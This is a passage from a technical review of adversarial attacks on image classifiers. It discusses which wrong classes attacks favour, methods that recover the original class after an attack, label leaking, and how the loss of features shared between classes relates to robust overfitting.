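In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) constructed a case in which favouring one wrong class makes an untargeted attack fail. A linear classifier has a single input value and three classes. Raising the input brings one wrong class closer, but never close enough within the perturbation budget to change the prediction, while lowering it can make the classifier choose the other wrong class. PGD moves in whichever direction increases the loss from its random starting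 point, so half of all starts end at the edge of the allowed range where the prediction is still correct, and an attack with two starts succeeds 75% of the time. Targeting each wrong class in turn always succeeds. They also tested a million random classifiers of this kind. PGD with two starts succeeded in 92.39% of cases where only one of the two wrong classes could be reached within the budget, and in every case where both could. They proved that targeting every class is at least as effective as the untargeted attack for linear models, but could not prove this for deep networks.

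In real networks, the most probable wrong class is often, but not always, the nearest one. Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on 365 kinds of scene. DeepFool, which moves towards the boundary it estimates to be nearest in Euclidean distance, reached the second-ranked class far more often than FGSM, which follows the cross-entropy gradient. Another 18.42% of DeepFool's adversarial examples ended in the third-ranked class. With so many classes, the second-ranked one may contribute only a small part of the gradient that FGSM follows, and a single large step can overshoot a nearby boundary.

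Schwinn and colleagues tested whether favouring a few classes makes attacks weaker. They designed a loss called Jitter, which rescales the network's logits and adds random noise to them so that the attack explores more directions. Against all 19 robust networks, Jitter left fewer images correctly classified than the best of three standard losses did. The difference was 13.8 percentage points for one network and between 0.03 and 2.3 points for the others. Rescaling also strengthens the attack, so the noise explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers added Jitter's parts one by one on the network with the 13.8-point difference, the noise accounted for 10.6 points. The small differences on the other networks suggest that ordinary untargeted attacks already find most of the errors within reach, even if they find them through the favoured classes.

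### Groups of related classes in adversarially trained networks

The derivation takes the prototypes and probabilities as given. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) studied how training arranges the classes. They took a trained network, removed its activation functions and batch normalisation, and replaced maximum pooling with average pooling. This made the network a linear function, so a single vector of input weights describes each class. They then computed the cosine between every pair of these vectors.

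In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the cosines formed two clear blocks. They were close to +1 between two animals or between two vehicles, and close to −1 between an animal and a vehicle. Networks trained on clean images showed the blocks much less clearly. The same contrast appeared on STL-10 and on subsets of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The researchers also trained two linear models, which the simplification does not change. The adversarially trained one again had blocks, although it classified only 29.21% of clean images correctly.

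The full networks had a similar structure. Bai and colleagues averaged the features of each class and found that the averages for related classes lay closer together after adversarial training. They also attacked the networks with 20-step PGD, both untargeted and aimed at each of the nine wrong classes. In the adversarially trained network, attacks succeeded mostly within the animal and vehicle groups, and the success rate of attacks from vehicles to animals fell almost to zero. This agrees with the measured confusion matrices, in which attacked animal images were mostly classified as other animals.

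When two classes have similar weights, the gap between their logits is harder to change. If two weight vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.9, their difference has a length of 0.45, and if the cosine is −0.9, the length is 1.95. By this measure, the same perturbation can change the cat–truck gap over four times as much as the cat–dog gap, so attacks can favour dog only if the cat–dog gap starts out smaller by an even larger factor. That is plausible, since with similar weights, features that raise the cat logit also raise the dog logit. But Bai and colleagues did not compare the gaps, and the simplified network only approximates the gradients of the real one.

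Bai and colleagues trained the same network designs on the same data with and without attacks, so their comparison is good evidence that adversarial training itself produces the clearer blocks. However, the link between the blocks and the errors is only a correlation. Related classes share visual features, which could shape the weights and the errors separately.

In a further experiment, Bai and colleagues changed the blocks directly by adding a penalty that draws the outputs for classes in the same group towards the group's average, then retraining the network. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.58% to 47.21% at the best checkpoint, and clean accuracy rose from 84.20% to 85.43%. If similarity between classes simply caused errors, the penalty should have reduced robustness. The gain under AutoAttack is small, about a quarter of the 2.42 points measured with 20-step PGD. The researchers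 did not report whether the penalty changed which classes the network confused, so the result provides little evidence about the direction of the errors.

### Changing which classes are present

Experiments that change the set of classes give stronger evidence about cause. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into the classes of CIFAR-10. They mainly studied whether networks that first predict human-readable attributes are more robust, but they also tested an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. They added five or ten new classes to the original ten and kept the network design and training procedure the same. A language model picked some new classes that resembled the originals and others that did not, and the researchers measured the similarity by the distance between the classes' average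 features.

An image generator produced each test picture from a list of numbers. The researchers added noise of limited length to that list, which could change the whole picture, rather than perturbing the pixels directly as other studies in this field do. With noise of length 0.8, the classifier's prediction changed for 0.02% of pictures in the original task and for 12.80% after the researchers added five similar classes.

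Adding any class makes the task larger, so the dissimilar classes serve as a control. With noise of length 0.5, predictions changed for 11.71% of pictures when the five new classes were similar and for about 1% when they were dissimilar. With ten similar classes, predictions changed for 9.91% of pictures, which is no more than with five. In this setting, adding similar classes made the predictions less stable, and the number of classes explains little of the effect.

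The researchers counted the changed predictions but did not report the new classes, so the experiment does not show that the pictures moved to the similar classes. They also used random noise, whereas the derivation concerns attacks that follow a gradient. They did not train the classifier on attacked images.

The dog-removal experiment of Tian and colleagues covers part of this gap, because it used an adversarially trained network and pixel attacks. The network retrained without dogs correctly classified more than half of the attacked cats that the old network had mistaken for dogs, so the dog class had helped cause many of those errors. The remaining cats were assigned to other classes, as one would expect if several wrong classes pull on an image at once and only the strongest is removed. However, retraining also changed the network's features, so the experiment cannot separate the pull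 of the dog prototype from the effect of everything else the network learned from pictures of dogs. Separating them would require holding the features fixed, moving one prototype, and checking whether the errors followed it.

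## Recovering the original class from the wrong prediction

Several research groups have tried to use class confusion patterns to recover the original class after an attack, without retraining the classifier. Their results depend heavily on whether the correction method has access to only the predicted label, all the logits, or the attacked image itself.

### What the predicted label reveals

A confusion matrix gives the probability of each prediction for a known source class. A defender needs the reverse, the probability of each source class $i$ for a known prediction $j$. Bayes' rule supplies it:

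$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{\pi_i P_{ij}}{\sum_k \pi_k P_{kj}},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of class $i$ among the incoming images.

In the three-class example used earlier, the network predicts "dog" for 0.48 of attacked cats, 0.65 of attacked dogs and 0.05 of attacked trucks. If the classes are equally common, an attacked image predicted as "dog" has a 55% chance of showing a dog, a 41% chance of showing a cat and a 4% chance of showing a truck. The best guess is therefore still the predicted class. This is also true for the other two predictions, so Bayes' rule changes no answers in this example.

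If the defender knew that a prediction of dog was wrong, the original class would be cat with 91% probability and truck with 9%. Choosing the most likely remaining class for each wrong prediction would correct 78% of this network's errors. Detecting that an image was attacked would not be enough, because the network still classifies 65% of the attacked dogs correctly.

Confused pairs are hard to reverse because each label is the right answer for one class and the usual wrong answer for the other. Suppose there are only cats and dogs, and an attack turns a share $a$ of each into the other. The probability that an attacked image predicted as a dog shows a cat is then

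$$\frac{a}{a + (1 - a)} = a.$$

Swapping the labels helps only if the attack's success rate $a$ is above 0.5. At $a = 0.5$, the predicted label gives no information about which of the two classes is correct. On an ordinarily trained network $a$ is close to 1, so swapping would recover nearly every attacked image, but it would also mislabel the clean ones. If half the incoming images are clean, a prediction of "dog" is as likely to come from a clean image of a dog as from an attacked image of a cat.

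With ten classes, the errors on one class also spread over several others. In the TRADES network that Tian and colleagues attacked, 34% of misclassified cats were labelled "dog". If that network's confusion matrix were exactly symmetric, 34% of its wrong "cat" predictions would be images of dogs. Even a defender who could detect every error would then correct only about a third of these by answering "dog", compared with 11% by guessing randomly among the other nine classes.

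### Looking up the original class

Li and colleagues built a lookup table of this kind and tested it. They attacked a set of images and grouped them by the class the network predicted afterwards. For each adversarial class $j$, they then averaged the probabilities that the network had given to every class $k$ before the attack:

$$p_j^k = \frac{1}{1 + n_j}\Big(\frac{1}{D} + \sum_{x \to j} p_k(x)\Big).$$

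Here $n_j$ is the number of images that the attack moved to class $j$, the sum runs over those images, and $D$ is the number of classes. The term $1/D$ acts like one extra image with equal probabilities for all classes, so the formula also works for a class that no attacked image reached. For a new attacked image with prediction $j$, the method outputs the class $k$ with the highest $p_j^k$.

On MNIST, the table built from the training images returned the network's original prediction for 40.15% of 10,000 attacked test images, where a random choice among the nine other classes would be right for 11.11%. For a ResNet-50 attacked with an untargeted version of FGSM on Places365, which has 365 scene classes, the figure was 16.30%, about 60 times the chance rate of 0.27%.

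The lookup also discards information that the attacked network still has. The next table shows how often the attacked ResNet-50 and the lookup each ranked the true class first or in the top five.

| Attack | Network, first | Network, top five | Lookup, first | Lookup, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | 16.72% | 64.06% | 12.52% | 32.82% |
| DeepFool | 42.54% | 82.59% | 13.15% | 36.48% |
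| FGSM towards a random class | 0.10% | 9.30% | 0.33% | 1.34% |
| FGSM towards the least likely class | 0.01% | 0.70% | 5.07% | 15.42% |

Under both untargeted attacks, keeping the network's prediction on the attacked image is more accurate than replacing it with the lookup's answer. The network's first answer is sometimes right because the attacks steer away from its original prediction, which was often wrong. Its top five answers do well because an untargeted attack often pushes the true class down only a few places. But the lookup gives the same answer for every image with the same wrong label.

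The lookup clearly beats the network only when the attack targets the least likely class. This attack pushes the true class far down the ranking, but its target is predictable because images of the same class tend to have similar least likely classes. When the target is random, the lookup's accuracy drops to near chance. The original class can therefore be recovered from the wrong label when the attack's target is predictable, even if the two classes are not similar.

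### Correcting the prediction from all the logits

Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) gave the correction method more information in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*. They trained a second, small network that takes the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier, but not the image, and outputs 1,000 corrected logits. The network has one hidden layer of 10,000 units. Its training data mix the logits of clean images (30%) with those of attacked images, each paired with the true label.

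On 1,000 images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, and the correction restored 75.4% of the predictions. When applied to the clean versions, it left 96.5% correct. A single-layer corrector, which can only add up weighted logits, recovered only 41.9% of the predictions on the attacked images. Adding a hidden layer lets the corrector learn conditional rules, such as raising "cat" when the dog logit is high and some third logit is also unusually high.

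To see which input logits mattered, the researchers measured how much the corrected logit of the true class rose when they slightly raised each one, and subtracted the average rise over all classes. The same few classes mattered most for a large share of the images, whatever the images showed, although the researchers had expected relationships between classes to explain the correction. They call these few the supporting classes. For PGD, the most important was usually "manhole cover". When they lowered the supporting classes' logits by 20, the correction almost always failed, even for images with no connection to those classes.

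The corrector thus relies heavily on traces that an attack leaves in unrelated logits, and those traces vary by attack. The following table shows the share of attacked images for which each corrector recovered the original class. MIM is a variant of PGD with momentum. The Carlini–Wagner attack, like DeepFool, searches for a small perturbation that causes a misclassification.

| Corrector trained on | PGD images | MIM images | DeepFool images | Carlini–Wagner images |
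|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% | 10.3% |
| MIM | 70.3% | 87.8% | 52.7% | 9.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 0.1% | 76.1% | 19.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.4% | 5.2% | 73.5% | 66.8% |

Li, Xie and colleagues attribute the transfer to overlap between the attacks' supporting classes, which they score at 0.97 for PGD and MIM and 0.86 for PGD and Carlini–Wagner. But overlap is symmetric, so overlap alone can't explain why the corrector trained on PGD recovers the original class for over half of the DeepFool images, while the one trained on DeepFool recovers it for none of the PGD images.

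Li, Xie and colleagues also remark that the adversarial label is "often completely irrelevant to the original one". Different settings may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that attacks mostly confuse similar classes. The strongest evidence for that finding comes from adversarially trained networks with ten classes. Li, Xie and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained networks with 1,000 classes, at twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and their PGD attack continues to perturb the image after crossing the first class boundary. In the lookup experiments, the original class was also harder to retrieve when the attack had to reach high confidence in the wrong one. A class can also rank second for a particular photograph because of its background or texture, even if the class has an unrelated meaning. They give no count, so the remark does not establish how often the adversarial label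 is irrelevant.

### Testing each pair of classes with noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used the attacked image as well. Their method adds random noise to the input and measures how the logits change. If an attack has changed the prediction from cat to dog, noise tends to shift the logits back towards cat, whereas the logits of an unattacked dog image show no consistent shift towards any class. The shift is usually too small to change the prediction, so noise alone does not recover the original class.

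For an image predicted as class $j$, the method compares $j$ with every other candidate class $i$. The difference between their logits, $f_{j,i}(x) = z_i(x) - z_j(x)$, is the log-odds of the pair. Adding noise $\eta$ changes it by

$$g_{j,i}(x, \eta) = f_{j,i}(x + \eta) - f_{j,i}(x).$$

Some pairs move more than others even on clean images. Noise may shift an ordinary dog picture noticeably towards cat and hardly at all towards truck. The method therefore measures the mean $\mu_{j,i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{j,i}$ of this change on clean images of class $j$, and computes a standardised score averaged over many noise samples:

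$$\bar g_{j,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\frac{g_{j,i}(x,\eta) - \mu_{j,i}}{\sigma_{j,i}}\right].$$

Each pair has its own threshold, chosen to keep false alarms at about 1%. If any candidate exceeds its threshold, the method flags the image as attacked, and the simplest correction is to answer with the candidate that exceeds its threshold by the most. Unlike the lookup, this method treats the usual confusion between two classes as a baseline and counts only drift beyond it as evidence.

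For their main results, Roth and colleagues replaced the simple rule with a logistic regression for each predicted class, trained on the scores of attacked images. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy from 96.2% to 2.6%. The correction raised accuracy on the attacked images to 92.7%, with 96.0% on clean images. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 55.2% on attacked images and 87.3% on clean ones. The correction also transferred better than the logit corrector, reaching 77.9% on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was not used to train it.

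### Attacking the image a second time

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, reverse attacks without a table of classes. They attack the adversarial image again, lowering the score of the current, wrong class until the prediction changes, and take the new prediction as the original class. If the first attack pushed an image of a cat just across the boundary into dog, a tiny step away from dog leads back to cat.

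The experiments covered seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 adversarial images for each combination. The second attack recovered the original class in at least 91% of cases for every combination, and it needed to change the images very little. On CIFAR-10, one multi-step attack had moved the images an average distance of 0.270, and the second attack changed the prediction after a distance of about 0.0008.

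The success rate fell when the first attack was targeted. For single-step attacks on CIFAR-10, the method recovered 95.7% of images aimed at the second most likely class, 27.0% of those aimed at the third and 12.2% of those aimed at the fifth. This drop is due more to the distance the attack moves the image than to the target's rank. A single-step attack has to move an image much further to reach an unlikely class, and another class may then lie between the image and its original region. With a multi-step attack, which finds a shorter path, the method still recovered 84.8% of images aimed at the fifth most likely class.

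The method assumes that another program has already detected the attack. The method changes the prediction for every image it receives, so a clean image that reaches it by mistake is misclassified. With one of the detectors that Morimoto and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, this happened to 13.4% of clean images.

Corrections applied after the attack largely fail against attackers who take them into account. A PGD attack averaged over noisy copies of the image cut Roth and colleagues' accuracy after correction from 92.7% to 56.0%. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) examined nine defences, including the log-odds test, and found that seven gave only marginal protection against attackers who adapted to them.

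Correcting a wrong prediction doesn't move the classifier's boundaries, so small perturbations can still cross them. The attacker only has to find one that also misleads the corrector, which has learned from attacks generated in advance. Adversarial training puts the defender in a better position because it computes new attacks against the current network at every step and moves the boundaries in response. Most work on class confusion therefore now tries to build confusion patterns into training.

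### When the network learns to read the label from the attack

Learning to reverse an attack can also go wrong during training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier partly on FGSM images. The classifier was then more accurate on images under an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255 (88.7%) than on clean test images (76.6%), although an attack that works should never increase accuracy.

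They named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label $y$ to compute the perturbation. Every term in the gradient derived earlier contains $-w_y$, the direction away from the true class's prototype, so the perturbation carries information about the true label. Because FGSM takes a single step, the resulting change is simple and regular enough for the network to learn to recognise. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack doesn't use it. They re-examined the handwritten-digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed earlier.

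In the experiments, the effect disappeared with a multi-step attack, whose output is less regular, and with an attack that did not use the true label. A network trained with single steps towards the least likely class scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under the same attack.

Later results complicate the second remedy. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained six CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different single-step attack. The attacks either raised the loss on the true class, targeted the least likely class, or targeted the most confusing class (the most probable wrong one). Each attack started from either the clean image or a random point within the perturbation budget.

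| Attack used in training | Clean images | Under FGSM | Under seven-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 89.8% | 55.8% | 48.0% |
| Least likely class | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class, random start | 91.4% | 46.6% | 36.0% |
| Most confusing class | 86.4% | 70.7% | 40.3% |
| Most confusing class, random start | 89.9% | 62.6% | 48.4% |

The first network could undo FGSM almost perfectly but had no resistance to PGD. It had even lost much of its ability to classify clean images, which contain no perturbation for it to use. Targeting the least likely class produced the same false robustness, even though that attack did not follow the gradient for the true label. A random start prevented the collapse in both cases, and targeting the most confusing class prevented it even without a random start.

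Two explanations for such results may both be partly right. The network may identify the label from the perturbation, as Kurakin and colleagues proposed. Even a perturbation towards the least likely class could reveal information about the label, since that class is probably different for a cat than for a truck. Alternatively, training may change the loss surface so that a single step no longer raises the loss. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) supports the second explanation. It reports label leaking even with attacks that did not use true labels, and describes a range of small perturbations in which a step along the gradient lowered the loss.

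*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) also treats the perturbation as a source of information. It separates a single-step adversarial image into information about the picture and information that the network itself has put into the perturbation. In catastrophic overfitting, a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. When this happens, some of the network's internal channels specialise in the perturbation and suppress those that respond to the picture. Wei and colleagues found that the network also loses almost all its cross-class features at that point, including features such as wheels, which are evidence for both automobiles and trucks.

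Multi-step attacks can also leak labels, at least to a separate corrector. When Li, Xie and colleagues applied their logit corrector to a DenseNet-121, it classified 88.29% of PGD-attacked ImageNet images correctly, although the original network's accuracy on clean images was only 74.47%. The corrector had no access to the images, so the extra accuracy must have come from the attack, which used the true labels. Some of the high recovery rates in this literature may therefore reflect label information leaked by the attack, which would be absent if the attacker didn't use the true label.

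## Whether robust networks rely on features shared between classes

An attack can make a network mistake an automobile for a truck more easily than for a frog, partly because automobiles and trucks share features such as wheels. Wei and colleagues argue that a network is most robust when it uses many such cross-class features, and that it loses robustness late in training because it stops using them.

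Researchers call this late loss robust overfitting. As adversarial training continues, robust accuracy on test images rises, peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Bai and colleagues measured 46.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint (the saved copy of the network with the highest robust accuracy) and 41.90% at the end of training. Keeping the best checkpoint avoids most of this loss. The cause still matters when changing how a network treats similar classes, because removing shared features might make the overfitting worse.

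### Measuring shared features

A class's logit is a sum of products, one for each feature. Wei and colleagues keep the products separate and call the resulting list the attribution vector of image $x$ for class $i$:

$$A_i(x) = \big(g(x)_1 W[i,1],\; \dots,\; g(x)_n W[i,n]\big).$$

Each entry gives the contribution of one feature to the logit. They attack every test image, compute its attribution vector for its true class, and average these vectors over the class to get $A_i$. The class correlation matrix contains the cosines between these averages:

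$$C[i,j] = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2}.$$

A value near 1 means that the same features support both classes in the same proportions. The Class Attribution Similarity (CAS) adds up the positive values outside the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max(C[i,j],\, 0).$$

With ten classes the sum has 90 terms, so CAS lies between 0 and 90.

In an invented example, a network has three features: wheels, a curved roof and a cargo bed. These features add 3, 2 and 0 to the automobile logit on automobile images, and 3, 0 and 2 to the truck logit on truck images. The cosine between the two vectors is 9/13, or 0.69. If further training reduces the contribution of wheels from 3 to 1 in both classes, the cosine falls to 0.20.

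Averaging over each class affects the result. When Wei and colleagues instead compared every image of one class with every image of another, the mean cosine similarities stayed near zero throughout training. A third version, which paired each image with its most similar image from the other class, showed the same trend as CAS.

### How the score changes during training

The main experiment trained a PreActResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The training attack was ten-step PGD, and the learning rate was divided by ten after epochs 100 and 150. With a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108. The table gives CAS, with robust accuracy in brackets, for this budget and two larger ones.

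| Stage of training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Best checkpoint | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| End of training | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At the standard budget, the average cosine similarity between two classes, counting negative values as zero, fell from 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the end of training.

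Robust overfitting is mild at very small perturbation budgets, grows up to about 8/255 and then shrinks. The fall in CAS between the best and last checkpoints follows the same pattern. At 2/255, the two checkpoints' correlation matrices hardly differed. CAS fell by 16.6 at 8/255 and by 9.1 at 16/255, while robust accuracy fell by 5.3 and 3.2 percentage points. Wei and colleagues suggest that a very large budget prevents the network from learning many cross-class features, so it has fewer to lose later in training.

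They found the same decline between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and in a small vision transformer, which has a very different design from the ResNet. In single-step training, CAS fell to 2.1 when catastrophic overfitting reduced robust accuracy almost to zero. Ordinary training gave scores that were much lower than those of adversarial training at its best and barely changed late in training. However, the researchers measured CAS on clean images for ordinary training, so the levels are not strictly comparable.

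### The proposed explanation

Wei and colleagues divide adversarial training into two stages. Early on, the loss is large and any feature that raises the true class's logit helps reduce it, so the network learns both cross-class and class-specific features. Later, the remaining loss is harder to reduce. Wheels in a truck image raise the automobile logit as well as the truck logit, but the label is 100% truck. The network therefore shifts weight from wheels to features found only in trucks. This lowers the loss on training images, but on new images the network relies less on wheels, which would have helped it rule out animals, ships and airplanes.

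Saliency maps, which highlight the image regions that matter most for a prediction, illustrate the idea. For one attacked image of an automobile, the map from the best checkpoint covered most of the car, including the wheels. The last checkpoint misclassified the image, and its map covered only the roof. The researchers chose such examples from images that the best checkpoint classified correctly and the last checkpoint did not, and they acknowledge that many features have no clear human interpretation.

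The explanation is incomplete because raising a similar class's logit is not enough to make training discard a feature. Softmax depends only on differences between logits. If wheels add 3 to both the truck and the automobile logits, the ratio between those two probabilities stays the same and the probability of every other class falls. The loss on the truck image therefore goes down, even with a label of 100% truck. For training to discard the feature, something else must outweigh this benefit, such as noise in the feature, a penalty on large weights or competition from other features.

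### A model with three classes

Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a small mathematical model, in which noise and a weight penalty supply that cost. Each image consists of six numbers: a class-specific feature for each of three classes ($E_1$, $E_2$, $E_3$) and a shared feature for each pair ($S_{12}$, $S_{13}$, $S_{23}$). In an image of class 1, the features $E_1$, $S_{12}$ and $S_{13}$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The other three are zero. The logit of class 1 is

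$$z_1 = w_1 E_1 + w_2\,(S_{12} + S_{13}),$$

and the other logits follow the same pattern. Training chooses two weights, $w_1$ for class-specific features and $w_2$ for shared ones, neither of which may be negative.

The attacker can change each number by up to ε, where ε is less than μ/2. For an image of class 1, the worst attack lowers the three active features by ε and raises the other three by ε. The true class then leads its two rivals by

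$$z_1 - z_2 = w_1(E_1 - 2\epsilon) + w_2(S_{13} - 2\epsilon),$$
$$z_1 - z_3 = w_1(E_1 - 2\epsilon) + w_2(S_{12} - 2\epsilon),$$

where $E_1$, $S_{12}$ and $S_{13}$ stand for the values before the attack. The feature $S_{12}$ has cancelled out of the first line because classes 1 and 2 both use it. A shared feature helps only against the class that lacks it, just as wheels help to tell a truck from a cat but not from an automobile.

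The loss is the negative of the smaller lead, plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ that keeps the weights from growing without limit. The smaller lead contains the smaller of $S_{12}$ and $S_{13}$. For two independent normal draws, the smaller one has an average of $\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. The expected loss is therefore

$$-(\mu - 2\epsilon)\,w_1 - \Big(\mu - 2\epsilon - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big) w_2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(w_1^2 + w_2^2\big).$$

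Setting the derivatives to zero gives $w_1 = (\mu - 2\epsilon)/\lambda$, which is positive for every allowed budget. For the shared features it gives $w_2 = (\mu - 2\epsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi})/\lambda$, provided that this is positive. If not, the best choice is $w_2 = 0$. Training thus keeps the shared features only below the budget

$$\epsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big).$$

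With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.359. The result agrees with the finding that CAS at the best checkpoint is lower for larger budgets.

### Whether the shared features would have helped

For shared features to explain robust overfitting, the discarded features must also have been useful. Wei and colleagues offer a theorem on this point: raising $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ increases the probability that the true class beats a given rival under attack. Write $t = w_2/w_1$ for the relative weight of the shared features and $m = (\mu - 2\epsilon)/\sigma$ for the margin that an attacked feature keeps, in units of noise. The probability is then

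$$\Phi\left(\frac{(1+t)\,m}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It rises as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, because combining two noisy pieces of evidence is more reliable than using one.

The proof compares the true class with one other class at a time, but an image is classified correctly only if the true class scores higher than both other classes. The next table gives the probability that it scores higher than a given one of them and the probability that it scores higher than both, for μ = 1 and σ = 0.5.

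| Budget ε | Shared weight | Beats a given rival | Beats both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Zero | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| 0.2 | Equal to $w_1$ | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| 0.4 | Zero | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| 0.4 | Equal to $w_1$ | 0.714 | 0.574 |

Without shared features, the correct class has the same lead over both rival classes, so if it outscores one, it outscores both. With shared features, each lead depends on a different noisy feature, and either lead can be lost. At a perturbation budget of 0.2, the extra evidence from shared features outweighs this risk. At 0.4, shared features still make the correct class more likely to outscore each rival considered separately, but they reduce robust accuracy by eight percentage points. The theorem holds for a single rival, but it does not show that shared features always improve robust classification.

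The point at which they stop helping is revealing. The true class beats both rivals when $(E_1 - 2\epsilon) + t\,(\min(S_{12}, S_{13}) - 2\epsilon)$ is positive. Starting from $t = 0$, the probability of this changes at the rate

$$\varphi(m)\Big(m - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big),$$

where φ is the normal density. The rate is positive when ε is below $\epsilon_0$ and negative when it is above. In this model, training therefore drops the shared features at exactly the budget where adding a little of them would begin to lower robust accuracy. Below the threshold it also chooses well. At a budget of 0.2, training sets the shared weight to 53% of $w_1$, which gives a robust accuracy of 0.920. The best possible ratio gives about 0.923.

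The model cannot reproduce robust overfitting, because its training loss is an average over the full distribution of images. With no finite training set to overfit, training and test accuracy are the same. The model supports the claim that large perturbation budgets discourage shared features, but not the claim that a network loses robustness by discarding them.

Three classes are also the least favourable case for sharing. With ten classes and a shared feature for each of the 45 pairs, each feature helps distinguish its two classes from the other eight. By the same calculation, the threshold is then about $(\mu - 0.186\sigma)/2$, or 0.454 in the example, close to the upper limit of 0.5. Shared features could therefore be more useful on CIFAR-10 than the small model suggests, although real classes do not all share features equally.

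Wei and colleagues prove a further theorem about label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. In their version, the earlier loss gets a weight of $1 - \beta$, and a new term rewards the average logit of the wrong classes with weight β. The threshold rises to

$$\epsilon_1 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{\mu}{1-\beta} - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big).$$

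For β = 0.1 this is about 0.415 in the example. The loss nearly guarantees this result, because in an image of class 1 the only evidence for the wrong classes comes from $S_{12}$ and $S_{13}$. Smoothing does not always improve accuracy. It raises the probability that the correct class outscores both wrong classes from 0.920 to 0.922 at a budget of 0.2, but lowers that probability from 0.655 to 0.648 at a budget of 0.4.

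### Cause or symptom

CAS and robust accuracy fall together late in training, but the experiments do not show that one causes the other, and some of the numbers fit poorly with a causal explanation. At the standard budget, CAS was higher at epoch 10 than at the end of training (16.7 against 9.0), but robust accuracy was lower (36.9% against 42.5%). So a network can become more robust while using fewer shared features, if other things improve enough.

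The timing also makes the correlation hard to interpret. Robust accuracy peaked eight epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, and anything else that changes after that cut will also correlate with the decline. Wei and colleagues also compute the score on attacked test images, whose features the attack has altered. A less robust network allows larger alterations, so a lower CAS might partly result from lost robustness. Computing the score on clean images at both checkpoints would help separate this effect from a change in which features the network uses.

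CAS may also fall because of neural collapse, a more general change in the network. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks for 400 epochs to study it in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. During neural collapse, the features of all images in a class draw close to the class average, and the class averages move as far apart as possible, at equal angles. With ten classes, the cosine between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, ends up at −1/9, so automobile is no closer to truck than to frog. The prototypes line up with the class averages, so the attribution vectors of related classes would probably become less alike too.

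Su and colleagues found neural collapse in adversarially trained networks, on both clean and attacked training images. It was much weaker in networks trained with TRADES, even though they fitted the training data equally well. Measuring CAS throughout a TRADES run would therefore help explain why the score falls under the standard recipe. If it stayed high with TRADES, neural collapse would be a plausible reason for that fall.

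Directly changing how much a network uses shared features would give stronger evidence. Bai and colleagues came closest to this with a penalty that draws the outputs for related classes together. With the penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 4.0 points, from 47.21% at the best checkpoint to 43.21% at the end of training, compared with a fall of 4.7 points without it. If growing separation between related classes were the main cause of robust overfitting, one would expect a larger improvement. But the researchers did not measure CAS, and a network can give similar outputs for two classes without using the same features.

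No published experiment appears to have added a loss term that keeps CAS itself high. Wei and colleagues leave applications to future work. Their suggestions include selecting synthetic training images by how classes relate and designing network modules that emphasise cross-class features.

If their explanation is right and networks stop using features shared between classes, the additional errors late in training should fall mostly outside the confused pairs. Losing wheels as a feature, for example, would make trucks harder to tell from animals, ships and airplanes, but not from automobiles. Comparing robust confusion matrices at the best and last checkpoints would test this prediction.

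### Memorised images

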